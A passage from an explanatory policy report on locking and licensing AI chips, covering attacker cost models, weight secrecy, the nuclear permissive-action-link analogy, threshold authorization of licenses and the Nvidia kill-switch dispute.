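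The training limit doesn't affect the thieves because eight chips would take centuries to reach it. A chip that blocked all training would stop them, but it would also block a lawful customer's fine-tuning. The "no" in the last row is the most optimistic entry in the table, because nobody has yet built a chip that reliably detects when it is doing part of a forbidden training run.

All four mechanisms also fail to prevent harmful use of a model by someone entitled to run it, a gap the table doesn't show. Aarne and Petrie explain that malice usually lies in how people use a result, not in the computation. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to fix or exploit them. They think a chip might block a few narrow categories, such as particularly risky biological data.

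### What a break costs

Real protections aren't perfect, so what matters is how much it costs to defeat them and what the attacker gains. The following example is this reference's own illustration, with made-up prices. Finding a way past a chip's protection costs $20 million once. Applying the method costs $5,000 per chip, and an unlocked chip is worth $40,000. Ignoring the cost of the theft itself, someone who steals *n* chips makes

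profit = *n* × ($40,000 − $5,000) − $20,000,000

The profit is zero at about 570 chips.

| Chips stolen | Cost of unlocking them | Value | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $20.0 million | $0.3 million | −$19.7 million |
| 285 | $21.4 million | $11.4 million | −$10.0 million |
| 2,400 | $32.0 million | $96.0 million | +$64.0 million |

At these prices, the $11.4 million shipment that thieves hijacked in California would contain 285 chips, too few to cover the cost of the research. The 2,400 chips that a smuggler moved through Malaysia would cover it several times over.

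The threshold of 570 applies to all the chips that anyone unlocks with the method, not just those from one theft, because a gang could sell its method to others. Smugglers reportedly brought 450,000 chips into China in two years. Spread over that many chips, a $20 million first break costs $44 a chip. Making the first break expensive therefore achieves little against smuggling on that scale, and the cost of unlocking each further chip matters more. If that cost exceeds $40,000, theft is unprofitable however many chips the thieves have.

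A tamper response can raise the cost of theft by ruining chips. If only half the attempts succeed, each attempt brings in $20,000 on average and costs $5,000, so the threshold rises to about 1,330 chips. If no more than one attempt in eight succeeds, theft is never profitable.

Unlike chips, weights can be copied for free, so an attacker needs only one success, which costs $20,005,000. Raising the per-chip cost from $5,000 to $50,000 would end chip theft but add only 0.2% to the cost of stealing the weights.

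A tamper response that ruins nine chips out of ten shows the same contrast. It makes unlocking chips for resale hopeless. But if any one of the server's eight chips can yield the key to the weights, and the attempts are independent, the thieves' chance of getting the key is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

Few estimates exist of what it would cost to break these mechanisms. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a chip design for running models, estimates that the design would raise the cost of extracting weights from about $1,000 to at least $50,000. It calls this a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, and recommends further protection for models that cost $50 million or more. But even for a $500,000 model, $50,000 is only a tenth of the training cost. That might still deter someone who couldn't sell or openly use the copy, but a competitor would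 get the model for much less than it cost to train. The estimate also covers only physical reverse engineering, and an attacker who measures the chip's power use might get the weights for less.

### Owners who fear getting caught

A lawful owner who wants to break a training rule has more to lose than a thief. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

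chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose a company expects to gain $200 million from a forbidden model and would lose $1 billion in fines and canceled chip deliveries if inspectors found out. Cheating would lose money on average if the chance of detection were above 20%. A seal that reveals tampering without preventing it could make detection that likely, as long as inspectors visit.

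The same seal does little to stop thieves, who don't expect to be inspected, or to keep weights secret. CNAS distinguishes three settings for governance hardware: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. O'Gara and colleagues summarize covert attackers as willing to spend a lot of money but wanting to avoid getting caught, and open attackers as not caring whether they are caught. A company evading a training rule is usually a covert attacker, while a thief with a workshop is an open one.

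Detection also depends on how many chips the owner must alter. If a company tampers with 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, inspectors who open 20 at random have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Defeating a cluster limit may take only ten altered chips, used as bridges between clusters, and the same inspection would then have a 0.2% chance of finding one. Rules that a few altered chips can defeat therefore need protection closer to what secrecy requires than to what theft prevention requires.

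### When every chip shares a secret

The illustration assumes that an attacker has to work on each chip separately. If all the chips share a secret that is enough to unlock them, the attacker can extract it from one chip and use it on the rest at almost no cost. The threshold for profitable theft falls only slightly, from about 570 chips to 500. But if defeating the lock on each chip separately would cost more than $40,000 per chip, theft would never be profitable without a shared secret, and with one it becomes profitable above 500 chips. If someone published the secret, even the thieves with eight chips could use it for free.

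Secrecy and verification would fail in the same way if chips shared keys. Someone who extracted a shared decryption key could read every model encrypted for that generation of chips. With a shared signing key, they could use an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer location checks for any chip in the world.

*Tamper Resistance*, a 2020 chapter from Ross Anderson's security textbook, describes two commercial versions of this problem. A bank card needs only moderate physical protection because a criminal who breaks one gets access to one account. In satellite television, a single break could let a pirate sell hundreds of thousands of cloned subscriber cards. More secure chips helped, but Anderson credits much of the improvement to lawsuits against pirates and better coordination of legal and technical measures.

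Petrie's main design stores no secrets on the chip. For off-switches that do, he recommends giving each security block a different secret, so that an attacker who scans one block can't unlock many others. He also suggests signing licenses for different batches of chips with different keys, which would limit the damage if someone stole one.

Giving each chip unique secrets doesn't help if every chip has the same design flaw. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module (a hardened device for storing keys) they had got hold of. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson reports that his team never found a way to attack the hardware of IBM's 4758 module, but did extract keys by sending it a series of permitted commands. Such an attack needs no drill or microscope and can be repeated on other devices for almost nothing,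 so protection that costs $100,000 per chip to defeat physically may cost very little to defeat through software. Leading AI chips don't even have a dedicated module of this kind, according to Baker and colleagues. Nvidia's use a processor that also handles other tasks.

### How long each protection must last

| Protection | It must hold until | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on a nuclear weapon | Someone recovers the weapon | Hours or days, if forces can reach it |
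| Lock on an AI chip | The chip is no longer worth using | About five years |
| Secrecy of model weights | The model no longer matters | A few years for most models, with no clear end for a dangerous ability |

A chip lock protects better as the chip loses value, because theft becomes less profitable. Suppose the $40,000 chip loses half its value every two years while the attacker's costs stay the same. After two years, the attacker must steal more than about 1,330 chips to profit. After four years, the threshold is 4,000, and after six, each chip is worth only the $5,000 it costs to unlock. Delay is therefore useful even if nobody recovers the chips, since thieves lose half the chips' value if the lock holds for two years.

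Attacks will probably get cheaper over time. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and ion beams used to inspect and alter chips are getting cheaper, and that methods of extracting secrets from a chip's power use and emissions keep improving. A device's protection can also weaken with age. *Tamper Resistance* describes a security module that had run for years with the same master keys. At power-up, about 90% of the relevant memory bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys.

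The owner of a nuclear weapon can upgrade its protections as attacks improve. The U.S. Department of Energy requires periodic assessments of new threats, and its staff must consider upgrading use control whenever they refurbish a weapon. A stolen chip won't be returned for an upgrade, so its lock has to withstand tools that didn't exist when engineers designed it.

The problem is worse for weights, because a thief can keep an encrypted copy until the encryption fails. Ansari notes that trusted execution environments have some of their cryptography built into the hardware, so an owner may have to replace the hardware if a method becomes obsolete. New hardware would protect future models but not the copies that thieves already have.

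### Where the goals conflict

Secrecy and use control need different responses to tampering. The flexHEG enclosure would wipe the secrets on its chips and could optionally destroy the AI chip too. Wiping a decryption key does little harm, because the owner can keep a spare elsewhere, so designers can make the sensors very sensitive. Destroying a chip by mistake costs $40,000. If each chip in a data center of 100,000 gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, there would be 100 false alarms a year. Those would be a nuisance if the enclosure only wiped keys, but would cost the owner $4 million a year if it destroyed chips.

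Transport can set off false alarms too. Some security modules erase themselves when they get too cold, to stop attackers from freezing the memory and reading it. Aircraft holds can reach −40°C, and Anderson's team bought modules on eBay that didn't work when they arrived.

Wiping secrets can also help a dishonest owner. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the tamper response erases several secrets, including the key the chip uses to sign claims about its work. An owner worried about an inspection could drill into a chip on purpose and blame an accident. Inspectors would have to treat a wiped chip as a failed check, or require copies of the records outside the enclosure. However, nobody can use the tamper response as a remote kill switch, because it is separate from the guarantee processor.

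Location checks conflict with another common protection for weights. Some developers want to keep their most sensitive data centers off the internet, but a chip needs a connection to answer a landmark server. O'Gara and colleagues list this conflict as an unsolved problem. They also note that sealed enclosures would keep a data center's own staff from repairing faulty chips.

Confidential computing may also hide forbidden training from an inspector.

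### Weights that open only on licensed chips

Combining mechanisms closes some gaps. The most useful combination encrypts a model's weights so that only chips with a valid operating license can decrypt them. If a server protected this way is stolen, the thieves can't read the weights or use the chips to run or train models, and copied weights don't work on other chips. The remaining gap is that the lawful owner can still use the chips for a forbidden training run.

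Aarne and Petrie describe a larger version, in which the chips enforce a rule that the weights of powerful models can't move to unapproved devices. They call this "a kind of logical wall" around a group of trusted chips. Criminals might still buy gaming chips, which are hard to control, but Aarne and Petrie think these buyers would be unlikely to pose a significant threat without the weights of a powerful model. That argument doesn't apply to powerful models whose weights are already public. The wall also can't stop a rival from training a similar model outside it, and ruling that out would require separate evidence.

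For secrecy, such a wall is only as strong as its weakest chip. Suppose 100,000 chips can decrypt the weights, and attackers have a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking any given chip while the model matters. The chance of a leak is then

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

If only 1,000 chips could decrypt the weights, the chance would be about 1%. A developer that serves millions of customers needs many chips, so it may have to divide them into groups with different keys. This limits the damage from a stolen key, but a break in any group still leaks the model, and a copied model can't be made secret again.

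Licenses can also help enforce location checks, and CNAS suggests combining the two in countries with a high risk of smuggling. Aarne and Petrie also see a use for license refusal in agreements between governments. A state could move chips to a secret data center and report them missing. The other parties would have less reason to suspect this if they could verify that nobody was still issuing licenses for those chips.

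Baker and colleagues warn that if verification hardware is built into an AI chip, tightening its security might mean delaying or redesigning the whole chip. One expert told them it was "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. They suggest separate verification hardware as an alternative. It could have a stronger enclosure and its own production schedule, but someone would have to make sure that the AI chip couldn't work without it.

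### Writing a requirement that someone can test

Compliance with a law that only required "tamper-proof" chips would be impossible to test. O'Gara and colleagues define the term as impossible for any relevant attacker to tamper with, given that attacker's abilities and budget, so it means little until someone names the attackers. A testable requirement has to state what is protected, against whom, for how long, and what happens when the protection fails. The table gives made-up examples for the three goals.

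| | Secrecy of weights | Denial of stolen chips | Training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | One model's weights | The computing power of exported chips | A limit of 10²⁶ operations per run |
| Adversary | Thieves with one server and $50 million | Smugglers with 2,400 chips and $50 million | The owner of 100,000 chips, who fears getting caught |
| Duration | Three years from release | Five years from sale | The length of the agreement |
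| The design fails the test if | Testers recover the weights once | Testers can unlock chips for under $40,000 each | Inspectors take more than two weeks to find tampering |
| Response to a real failure | Treat the weights as public | Stop exporting the design | Halt the run and withhold licenses |

If testers spent $20 million breaking the first chip and found that each further chip would cost $45,000 to break, the design would fail the secrecy test but pass the test for stolen chips.

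Petrie comes close to this form when he sets out to stop a secret project with $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. If the first break costs $20 million, each chip must cost at least

($1,000,000,000 − $20,000,000) ÷ 10,000 = $98,000

to unlock. That is more than twice the price of the chip in the illustration, because a project that wants the computing power for itself may accept a loss on every chip.

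Certification can help with testing, but a certificate may cover less than buyers think. Petrie and Aarne suggest a process modeled on FIPS 140-3, a four-level American standard for devices that protect keys. *Tamper Resistance* reports that a Swiss army knife can sometimes defeat a device at the third level. IBM's 4758 was certified at the highest level of an earlier version of the standard, but the certificate covered only the hardware, and Anderson's team got in through the software.

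The response to failure should also cover partial failures. The U.S. Department of Energy requires measures for cases where a use control feature is degraded, including substitute controls where needed. An AI chip with a broken meter raises the same problem. It could stop, continue at reduced speed, or run normally until an inspector arrives. Stopping is safest if thieves have the chip, but if a hospital is running its software on it, the hospital would lose service because of a faulty meter.

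## Where does the comparison with nuclear weapons fail?

If the lock on one of its nuclear weapons is faulty, a government can post extra guards until technicians repair it, but it can't do that for an AI chip that belongs to a cloud company and is running a hospital's software. AI researchers have nevertheless cited the weapon lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), as a precedent for controlling chips, though they draw different lessons from it.

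### How AI researchers use the comparison

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that several parties share control over the "start switch" for risky training runs. Chips would begin a run only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The paper cites PALs as a precedent, describing them as systems that require several authorized people to unlock a weapon. It infers that joint authorization would reduce the risk of error and malice, but calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios.

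That description fits the two-person rule better than it fits the PAL. A PAL checks whether the code is correct, but not how many people agreed to enter it. With some mechanical locks, two people could each hold part of the combination, but both worked for the same government. The Thor missiles stationed in Britain from 1959 to 1963 are a closer precedent, because launching one required both a British and an American key.

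Joint control of training would also require more of the people involved. An officer who enters a valid code doesn't have to judge whether the attack is wise, but someone voting on a training run has to know enough about it to judge the risk. The developer may want to keep that information secret.

The introductory website AISafety.info lists designing chips for multilateral control, "similar to" PALs, as one option for enforcement. But PALs let the United States keep control of weapons on allied aircraft, so they are a precedent for denying use to the holder, not for sharing authority among countries. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use PALs to show that a country may benefit from giving safety technology to a rival.

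*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that states treat advanced chips like fissile material, but notes that designers can make chips lock themselves after tampering or require periodic authorization. Uranium can't have a lock built into it, so in this respect a chip is more like a finished weapon, which can.

### Customers instead of soldiers

The United States keeps its few thousand nuclear weapons in government custody, whereas companies have sold millions of AI chips to customers around the world. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment notes that states have always monopolized the nuclear material in weapons programs, but that private firms are central to developing, making and distributing computing power.

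Panda also recommends learning from the American program that vets people who work with nuclear weapons. A cloud company could vet its own staff this way, but vetting does nothing about a customer who bought the chips to break the rules.

If a company sells a chip to the customer whose use a rule is meant to limit, the chance of losing possession, which is the first factor in Stevens's formula, is already 100%. The allied airfields of 1960 are therefore a better comparison than a guarded American bunker. The nuclear case still shows that a lock can restrain someone who already holds the object, but we can't assume that guards will protect the lock on a chip.

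How strong each lock must be also depends on how many devices there are and how much harm one unlocked device could do. If attackers defeated one lock in 10,000, they would probably get no weapons from an arsenal of 4,000, but they would get 500 chips out of five million. A single working weapon could destroy a city, whereas 500 H100s would take about 16 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A system of chip locks can therefore tolerate scattered failures, as Petrie's design does.

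### Chips that are nearly always in use

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so a nuclear weapon's lock should almost always keep it disabled. Most AI chips, by contrast, are meant to run day and night, and almost all of their work is lawful.

If one computing job in 10,000 is forbidden and a chip classifies jobs with 99% accuracy, it would probably stop the forbidden job, but also about 100 lawful ones. A $40,000 chip with a five-year life costs its owner about $22 for each idle day, so mistakenly shutting down 100,000 chips for one day would waste about $2.2 million, not counting the harm to customers.

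The practice of keeping a weapon locked until headquarters sends a code therefore doesn't transfer well to AI hardware, but the official definition of use control still fits, because it includes allowing timely authorized use as well as preventing unauthorized use.

Commercial products are a better guide than nuclear weapons to daily operation. CNAS (2024) compares chip operating licenses with the product licenses that unlock proprietary software, and cites Google, which remotely checks that the chips in its data centers have not been compromised. These systems show that checks can run constantly without disrupting normal use, but, like Intel On Demand, they are weak evidence of whether such controls can resist physical attack.

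### No single forbidden event

A PAL has to prevent only one event, a nuclear detonation, and it does so by interrupting circuits the weapon needs. Training a forbidden AI model uses the same circuits as lawful work, so interrupting them would stop the lawful work too.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts data center inspections with nuclear inspections. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons material by measuring how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but they would find no physical traces in a data center that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. Gargiulo and Kulp showed that a chip's power use can reveal training, but this works only while the training is happening.

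It is also hard to say how much computing is dangerous. Panda points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency can define a "significant quantity" of nuclear material based largely on physics. For plutonium, the figure is 8 kg. Computing power has no such figure, because data, training methods and model design also affect how dangerous a model is. The 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. A hundred H100s could reach 10²³ operations in about a month.

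The parts of the comparison that hold come more from arms control than from weapon locks. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a treaty that would require verification mechanisms in the chips used for very large training runs. It argues that, with certain preparations, most of the foreseeable difficulties would be ones that nuclear arms control has already overcome. The argument applies only to AI development that needs a great deal of computing.

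Tim Fist, quoted by CNAS (2024), gives the example of seismometers, which support treaties that limit underground nuclear tests above a certain size. The comparison works for large data centers, which are hard to hide, but a month's work on a hundred chips would be much easier to miss.

According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export control body, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. This concentration makes chips easier to track. But chips aren't radioactive, so border officials can't detect them as they might detect uranium.

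### No force to retake the chips

Delaying the use of a stolen nuclear weapon is valuable because armed forces might retake it in the meantime. Nobody will retake smuggled chips from a foreign data center, so delaying their use has to be valuable for some other reason.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests that controls on computing power may affect when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads, so society should use the extra time to prepare. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, for example, a year's delay would let companies fix many of them before criminals had a similar model. Delay is therefore still useful, as with nuclear weapons, but the lock has to hold for as long as the preparations take, which could be years.

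Sabotage is the closest thing in the AI literature to a nuclear recovery force. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten their rivals' AI infrastructure to deter them from seeking dominance through AI. An attack could stop a data center, but it couldn't recover weights that someone had already copied.

### Weights that people can copy

A thief who steals a nuclear weapon gets only that one weapon, and a thief who steals the design drawings still needs fissile material, specialized equipment and skilled people to build one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites historical research showing that access to design information has often not been enough to build a bomb.

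Weights are information too, but if a developer's weights become public, a person with moderate expertise can use the model without repeating the expensive training run. The paper therefore finds no obvious nuclear parallel to releasing weights.

The distinction between protecting information and controlling use also applies to AI, but the priorities are different. After a leak of nuclear weapons information, the scarcity of fissile material is still a barrier to building a weapon, whereas an AI leak can defeat controls on large training runs.

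### Secret locks and open locks

American officials classify the details of PALs, but *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls for the proposed flexHEG enclosure to be fully open source so that anyone can audit it. The enclosure should still be able to resist tampering by a state. Owners could compile the firmware updates from public code, and the device would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review.

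Only the United States needed confidence in its PALs, because the Soviet Union didn't have to install them. Petrie and colleagues intend flexHEG to act as a trusted third party between states, so China would need confidence that an American-designed enclosure couldn't spy on its chips or shut them down. The United States would need the same confidence in a Chinese design.

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival that helps develop a verification mechanism might insert a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. They suggest developing the mechanism in the open and offering large rewards to people who find flaws. Openness also helps attackers, but the strongest of them might obtain secret plans anyway.

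Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues suggest monitoring the supply chain, including random inspections. If 1% of the enclosures contained a hidden change that inspectors could recognize, examining 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Recognizing the change may be harder than inspecting enough enclosures, since it could be a few altered transistors.

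The nuclear practice of protecting information about weaknesses more carefully than information about how the lock works would still be useful with an open design. A researcher who finds a flaw in flexHEG's firmware could report it privately and publish it once owners had installed a fix. This works less well for hardware flaws, which an update may not be able to fix.

Arms control is a closer precedent than PALs for equipment that rivals must both trust. Inspectors verifying warheads need information about weapons whose details the owners want to keep secret, so engineers developed "information barriers", which reveal only enough to check compliance. An AI chip that proves it stayed within a training limit without revealing the model would work in a similar way.

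### What the United States could share with rivals

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Some of these efforts failed, and Ding found that success depended on how complex the technology was and how much the two sides trusted each other. Sharing complex technology requires specialists from both sides to work closely together, and each side risks exposing its secrets.

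The early PAL was simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, when both countries wanted to avoid accidental escalation. Other accounts date the American offer to 1971, so the first exchange may have been only an outline. Sharing was harder by the time of China's request in the early 1990s, because explaining the locks then meant revealing weapon designs.

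A separate device attached to a chip's network connection would be relatively easy to explain to a rival, much like an early PAL, but easier to bypass than thousands of locks built into the chip's circuits. A rival couldn't check those built-in locks thoroughly without studying the chip. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposals avoid part of this problem by keeping the verification hardware independent of the AI chip's specifications.

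An AI treaty that limits training would require verification, which locks on nuclear weapons did not. The United States could benefit from Soviet locks without inspecting them, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to prevent unauthorized launches. Sharing methods for protecting model weights from theft would be similar, since each developer wants to protect its own model. But a government might want to evade a limit on its own training, so its rivals would need proof that the lock enforcing the limit worked.

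### Whether to keep the comparison

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a strong case for dropping the comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, and none of its inputs is as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. A first nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The article argues that nuclear comparisons raise false hopes of stopping AI models from spreading and take time away from more practical work. It suggests following the example of bodies such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization instead.

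These objections are strongest against an AI version of the nuclear nonproliferation system. They matter less for the narrower comparison with locks, since a lock can be useful on something that isn't a weapon. The article cites chip smuggling as evidence that governments can't control access to computing power. Smuggling shows the limits of export controls, but it is also the main reason to want a lock that still works after a chip crosses a border.

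Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, makes the best case for keeping the comparison. She finds that it can supply concepts, warn against approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. The two technologies don't have to be closely alike for the comparison to help in these ways, and their differences can also be instructive. For chips, the most useful ideas are that secrecy and use control are separate and that locking out an authorized user is also a failure.

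The comparison is least reliable as evidence that a chip lock would work. PALs show that a government can put locks on weapons that it owns, guards and maintains, but a chip lock would have to keep working for years in the possession of a customer who might want to defeat it. The poor record of trusted execution environments and hardware security modules against physical attack is more relevant evidence.

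## Who holds the keys, and what if they refuse a lawful user?

A lock that can stop a hostile customer from using a chip for years can do the same to an honest customer whose license nobody will renew. The nuclear definition of denial of authorized use covers only unauthorized acts, but an accident or a lawful decision by the license issuer could also lock out a chip owner.

Making the lock stronger increases the risk of shutting out lawful users. If a hospital's technicians can bypass a weak lock when the licensing service fails, thieves can bypass it too, and fixing the weakness stops both groups.

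### How a lawful owner could get locked out

Small failures would be routine. A data center with 100,000 chips and 30-day licenses would need about 3,300 renewals a day. If one renewal in 1,000 failed, about three chips a day would stop until someone fixed the error. With one-day licenses, 100 chips a day would stop.

Secure sites often have no internet connection, but they still need licenses. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in their interim report on flexHEG, suggest using a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, so that licenses could come in without anything leaking out. This wouldn't work with the security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design, because each block first has to send a random number to the issuer.

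A stolen signing key is harder to deal with, because the matching public key is permanently built into Petrie's blocks. If the issuer stopped using the stolen key, lawful owners' chips would stop while the thieves kept theirs running. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie also warned about theft of the key a chipmaker uses to sign firmware. A thief could make altered firmware look genuine, and that firmware could presumably disable chips as well as unlock them.

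If five million chips at $40,000 each depended on one signing key, destroying every copy of that key would eventually disable $200 billion of hardware. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several distant places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

An issuer can also lock out a lawful owner by refusing to renew a license, even when all the equipment works as designed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents this power as a benefit, since authorities could approve or deny renewals based on current risks, legal status or compliance with safety rules. But a chip can't distinguish the refusal of a smuggler from the refusal of a lawful company that has fallen out of favor.

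### One copy of the code or many

Nuclear planners had to decide how many people should hold the codes. If only one headquarters had them, an enemy could leave every weapon locked by destroying it, but if every unit had them, one disloyal officer might be enough for an unauthorized launch. Scholars call this the "always/never" dilemma, because the weapons must always work when properly ordered and never otherwise.

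Suppose that each place with a copy of the code has a 10% chance of being unreachable in a crisis and a 1% chance of leaking the code. With *n* independent copies,

P(no copy is reachable) = 0.1ⁿ

P(at least one copy leaks) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With one copy of the key, there is a 10% chance that it is unreachable and a 1% chance that it leaks. With five copies, the chance that none is reachable falls to 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one leaks rises to almost 5%.

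The American armed forces used coded locks on weapons dispersed in Europe, where the codes could stay at headquarters, but for a long time had none on submarines.

Central control also assumes that the people at the center are reliable. A general who served under Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, later said he used to worry that Power wasn't stable. Before the locks, Power could have launched the force himself under certain conditions.

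### A company or a government

Nvidia could probably issue chip licenses with the least new infrastructure, since it already signs its chips' firmware. But its customers would depend on a supplier with its own commercial interests. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra compares such licenses to the digital locks on films and music, which have tied consumers to particular providers and made products obsolete. A chipmaker could, for example, stop renewing licenses for old chips when it wanted to sell new ones. The company might also go out of business before its chips wore out, and someone else would have to take over the keys.

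A government is better placed to enforce export rules, because it can combine license requests with intelligence about smuggling. Its own citizens may be able to challenge a refusal in court, but foreign customers have less protection if the government withholds renewals during an unrelated dispute. Licenses that name individual chips would let a government refuse one company or country while everyone else's chips kept working. That would make enforcement more precise, but it would also make renewals easier to use as political pressure.

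Giving the keys to a company doesn't fully protect customers from its government, because the company has to obey the law at home.

### Three signatures out of five

Several parties could share the decision through threshold authorization, in which a license is valid only if a minimum number of them sign it. Suppose five parties each have their own private key. The chip stores the five matching public keys and accepts a license with valid signatures from any three of them.

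In general, if *k* of *n* parties must sign,

refusals needed to block a license = *n* − *k* + 1

If a license needs approval from three of five parties, it takes 5 − 3 + 1 = 3 refusals to block it. One or two abusive parties can't issue or block a license on their own, but three that refuse together can stop every chip in the system once the existing licenses run out.

The table assumes that each party has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign and a 1% chance of having its key stolen, and that these events are independent.

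| Signatures required | Refusals that block a license | Chance of a blocked license | Chance that thieves can forge one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 20 million |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 10 billion |

Requiring three of five keyholders to approve protects better against both forgery and a shutdown by one party than relying on a single holder. Requiring all five makes forgery almost impossible but lets any one party shut everything down.

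The assumption that the parties are independent matters most when they are governments. If three of the five always follow the US government's lead, the US government can approve or block every license by itself. Requiring four signatures would let the other two block a license, but they couldn't approve one on their own.

Petrie and colleagues propose that flexHEG rule changes require approval from a minimum number of parties, so that no single party could impose excessive restrictions. Each approved update could also change who has a vote and how many votes the next update needs. Under a three-of-five rule, three parties could vote to remove the other two, unless membership changes needed more votes. The interim report lists the consequences of changing the voters as an open question.

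Petrie and colleagues also suggest a safeguard against refusals and harsh new rules. An owner could always return a chip to a permanently approved set of basic rules, which might limit only the size of clusters. A company that lost its license could then keep serving customers on small clusters. But if the option needed nobody's approval, thieves could use it too. A limit on cluster size would barely affect someone with a single stolen server, so this protection for lawful owners would make it harder to keep stolen chips from being used.

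By contrast, Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in registered data centers at any time. Chips would run only while both governments allowed it. If each government had the table's 10% chance of refusing, the chance of a shutdown would be 19%. The designers accept this risk because they want neither side to be able to break an agreement on AI development.

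### Kill switches, backdoors and the Clipper chip

On July 31, 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in H20 chips sold in China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator cited American proposals for location tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had "mature" technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025).

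The regulator may have mistaken a feature that engineers could build for one that Nvidia had built. Petrie suggested in 2024 that the H100 had security features that could support licenses, but that isn't evidence of an off-switch in the H20. Still, a Chinese buyer would find it hard to prove that a chip had no hidden off-switch.

A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a statement against kill switches and backdoors, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and noted that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its chips. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

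The statement treats secret access and a publicly documented lock as nearly the same, but owners would know about an operating license, and outside experts could examine its design. The main proposals also cover powerful data center chips, not every processor in a scanner or game console. The parking-brake comparison is harder to answer, because knowing that the dealer has a remote control doesn't help the driver when the dealer uses it.

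Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The encryption method was classified, so outside experts could not judge its strength.

In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a way for users to block the government's access. Each chip sent a 128-bit field that investigators needed to recover the key, and the receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit code. A user could try false fields until one passed, which would take about 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but the government couldn't decrypt it.

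Blaze's attack let users escape the control, whereas Nvidia's main worry is that outsiders would take it over. A small design mistake could similarly defeat a chip lock without physical tampering. The Clipper chip also failed commercially. It was defunct by 1996, and the Justice Department had been its only significant buyer.

The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, gives three reasons why location checks wouldn't repeat this history:

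- Companies could add them with a software update, without new hardware.
- The software would read no content, whereas the Clipper chip existed to give the government access to private calls.
- Companies would run the checks openly and tell the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

It adds that a check would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, and that data center operators already monitor each chip's power use and temperature. The comparison is fair, since Gargiulo and Kulp could recognize training from a chip's power use, and a location check can't reveal whether a chip is being used for training.

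The assurance about government access is weaker because the bill as introduced would have let the Commerce Department keep its own record of chips' locations and users. Location alone can also be sensitive, for example if a government wants to hide a military data center. For sites without an internet connection, the CAIS Action Fund points to audits and certifications as alternatives.

These replies work for software that can only report a location. They don't answer the objection to operating licenses, which are supposed to stop chips from working.

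### An extension of American power

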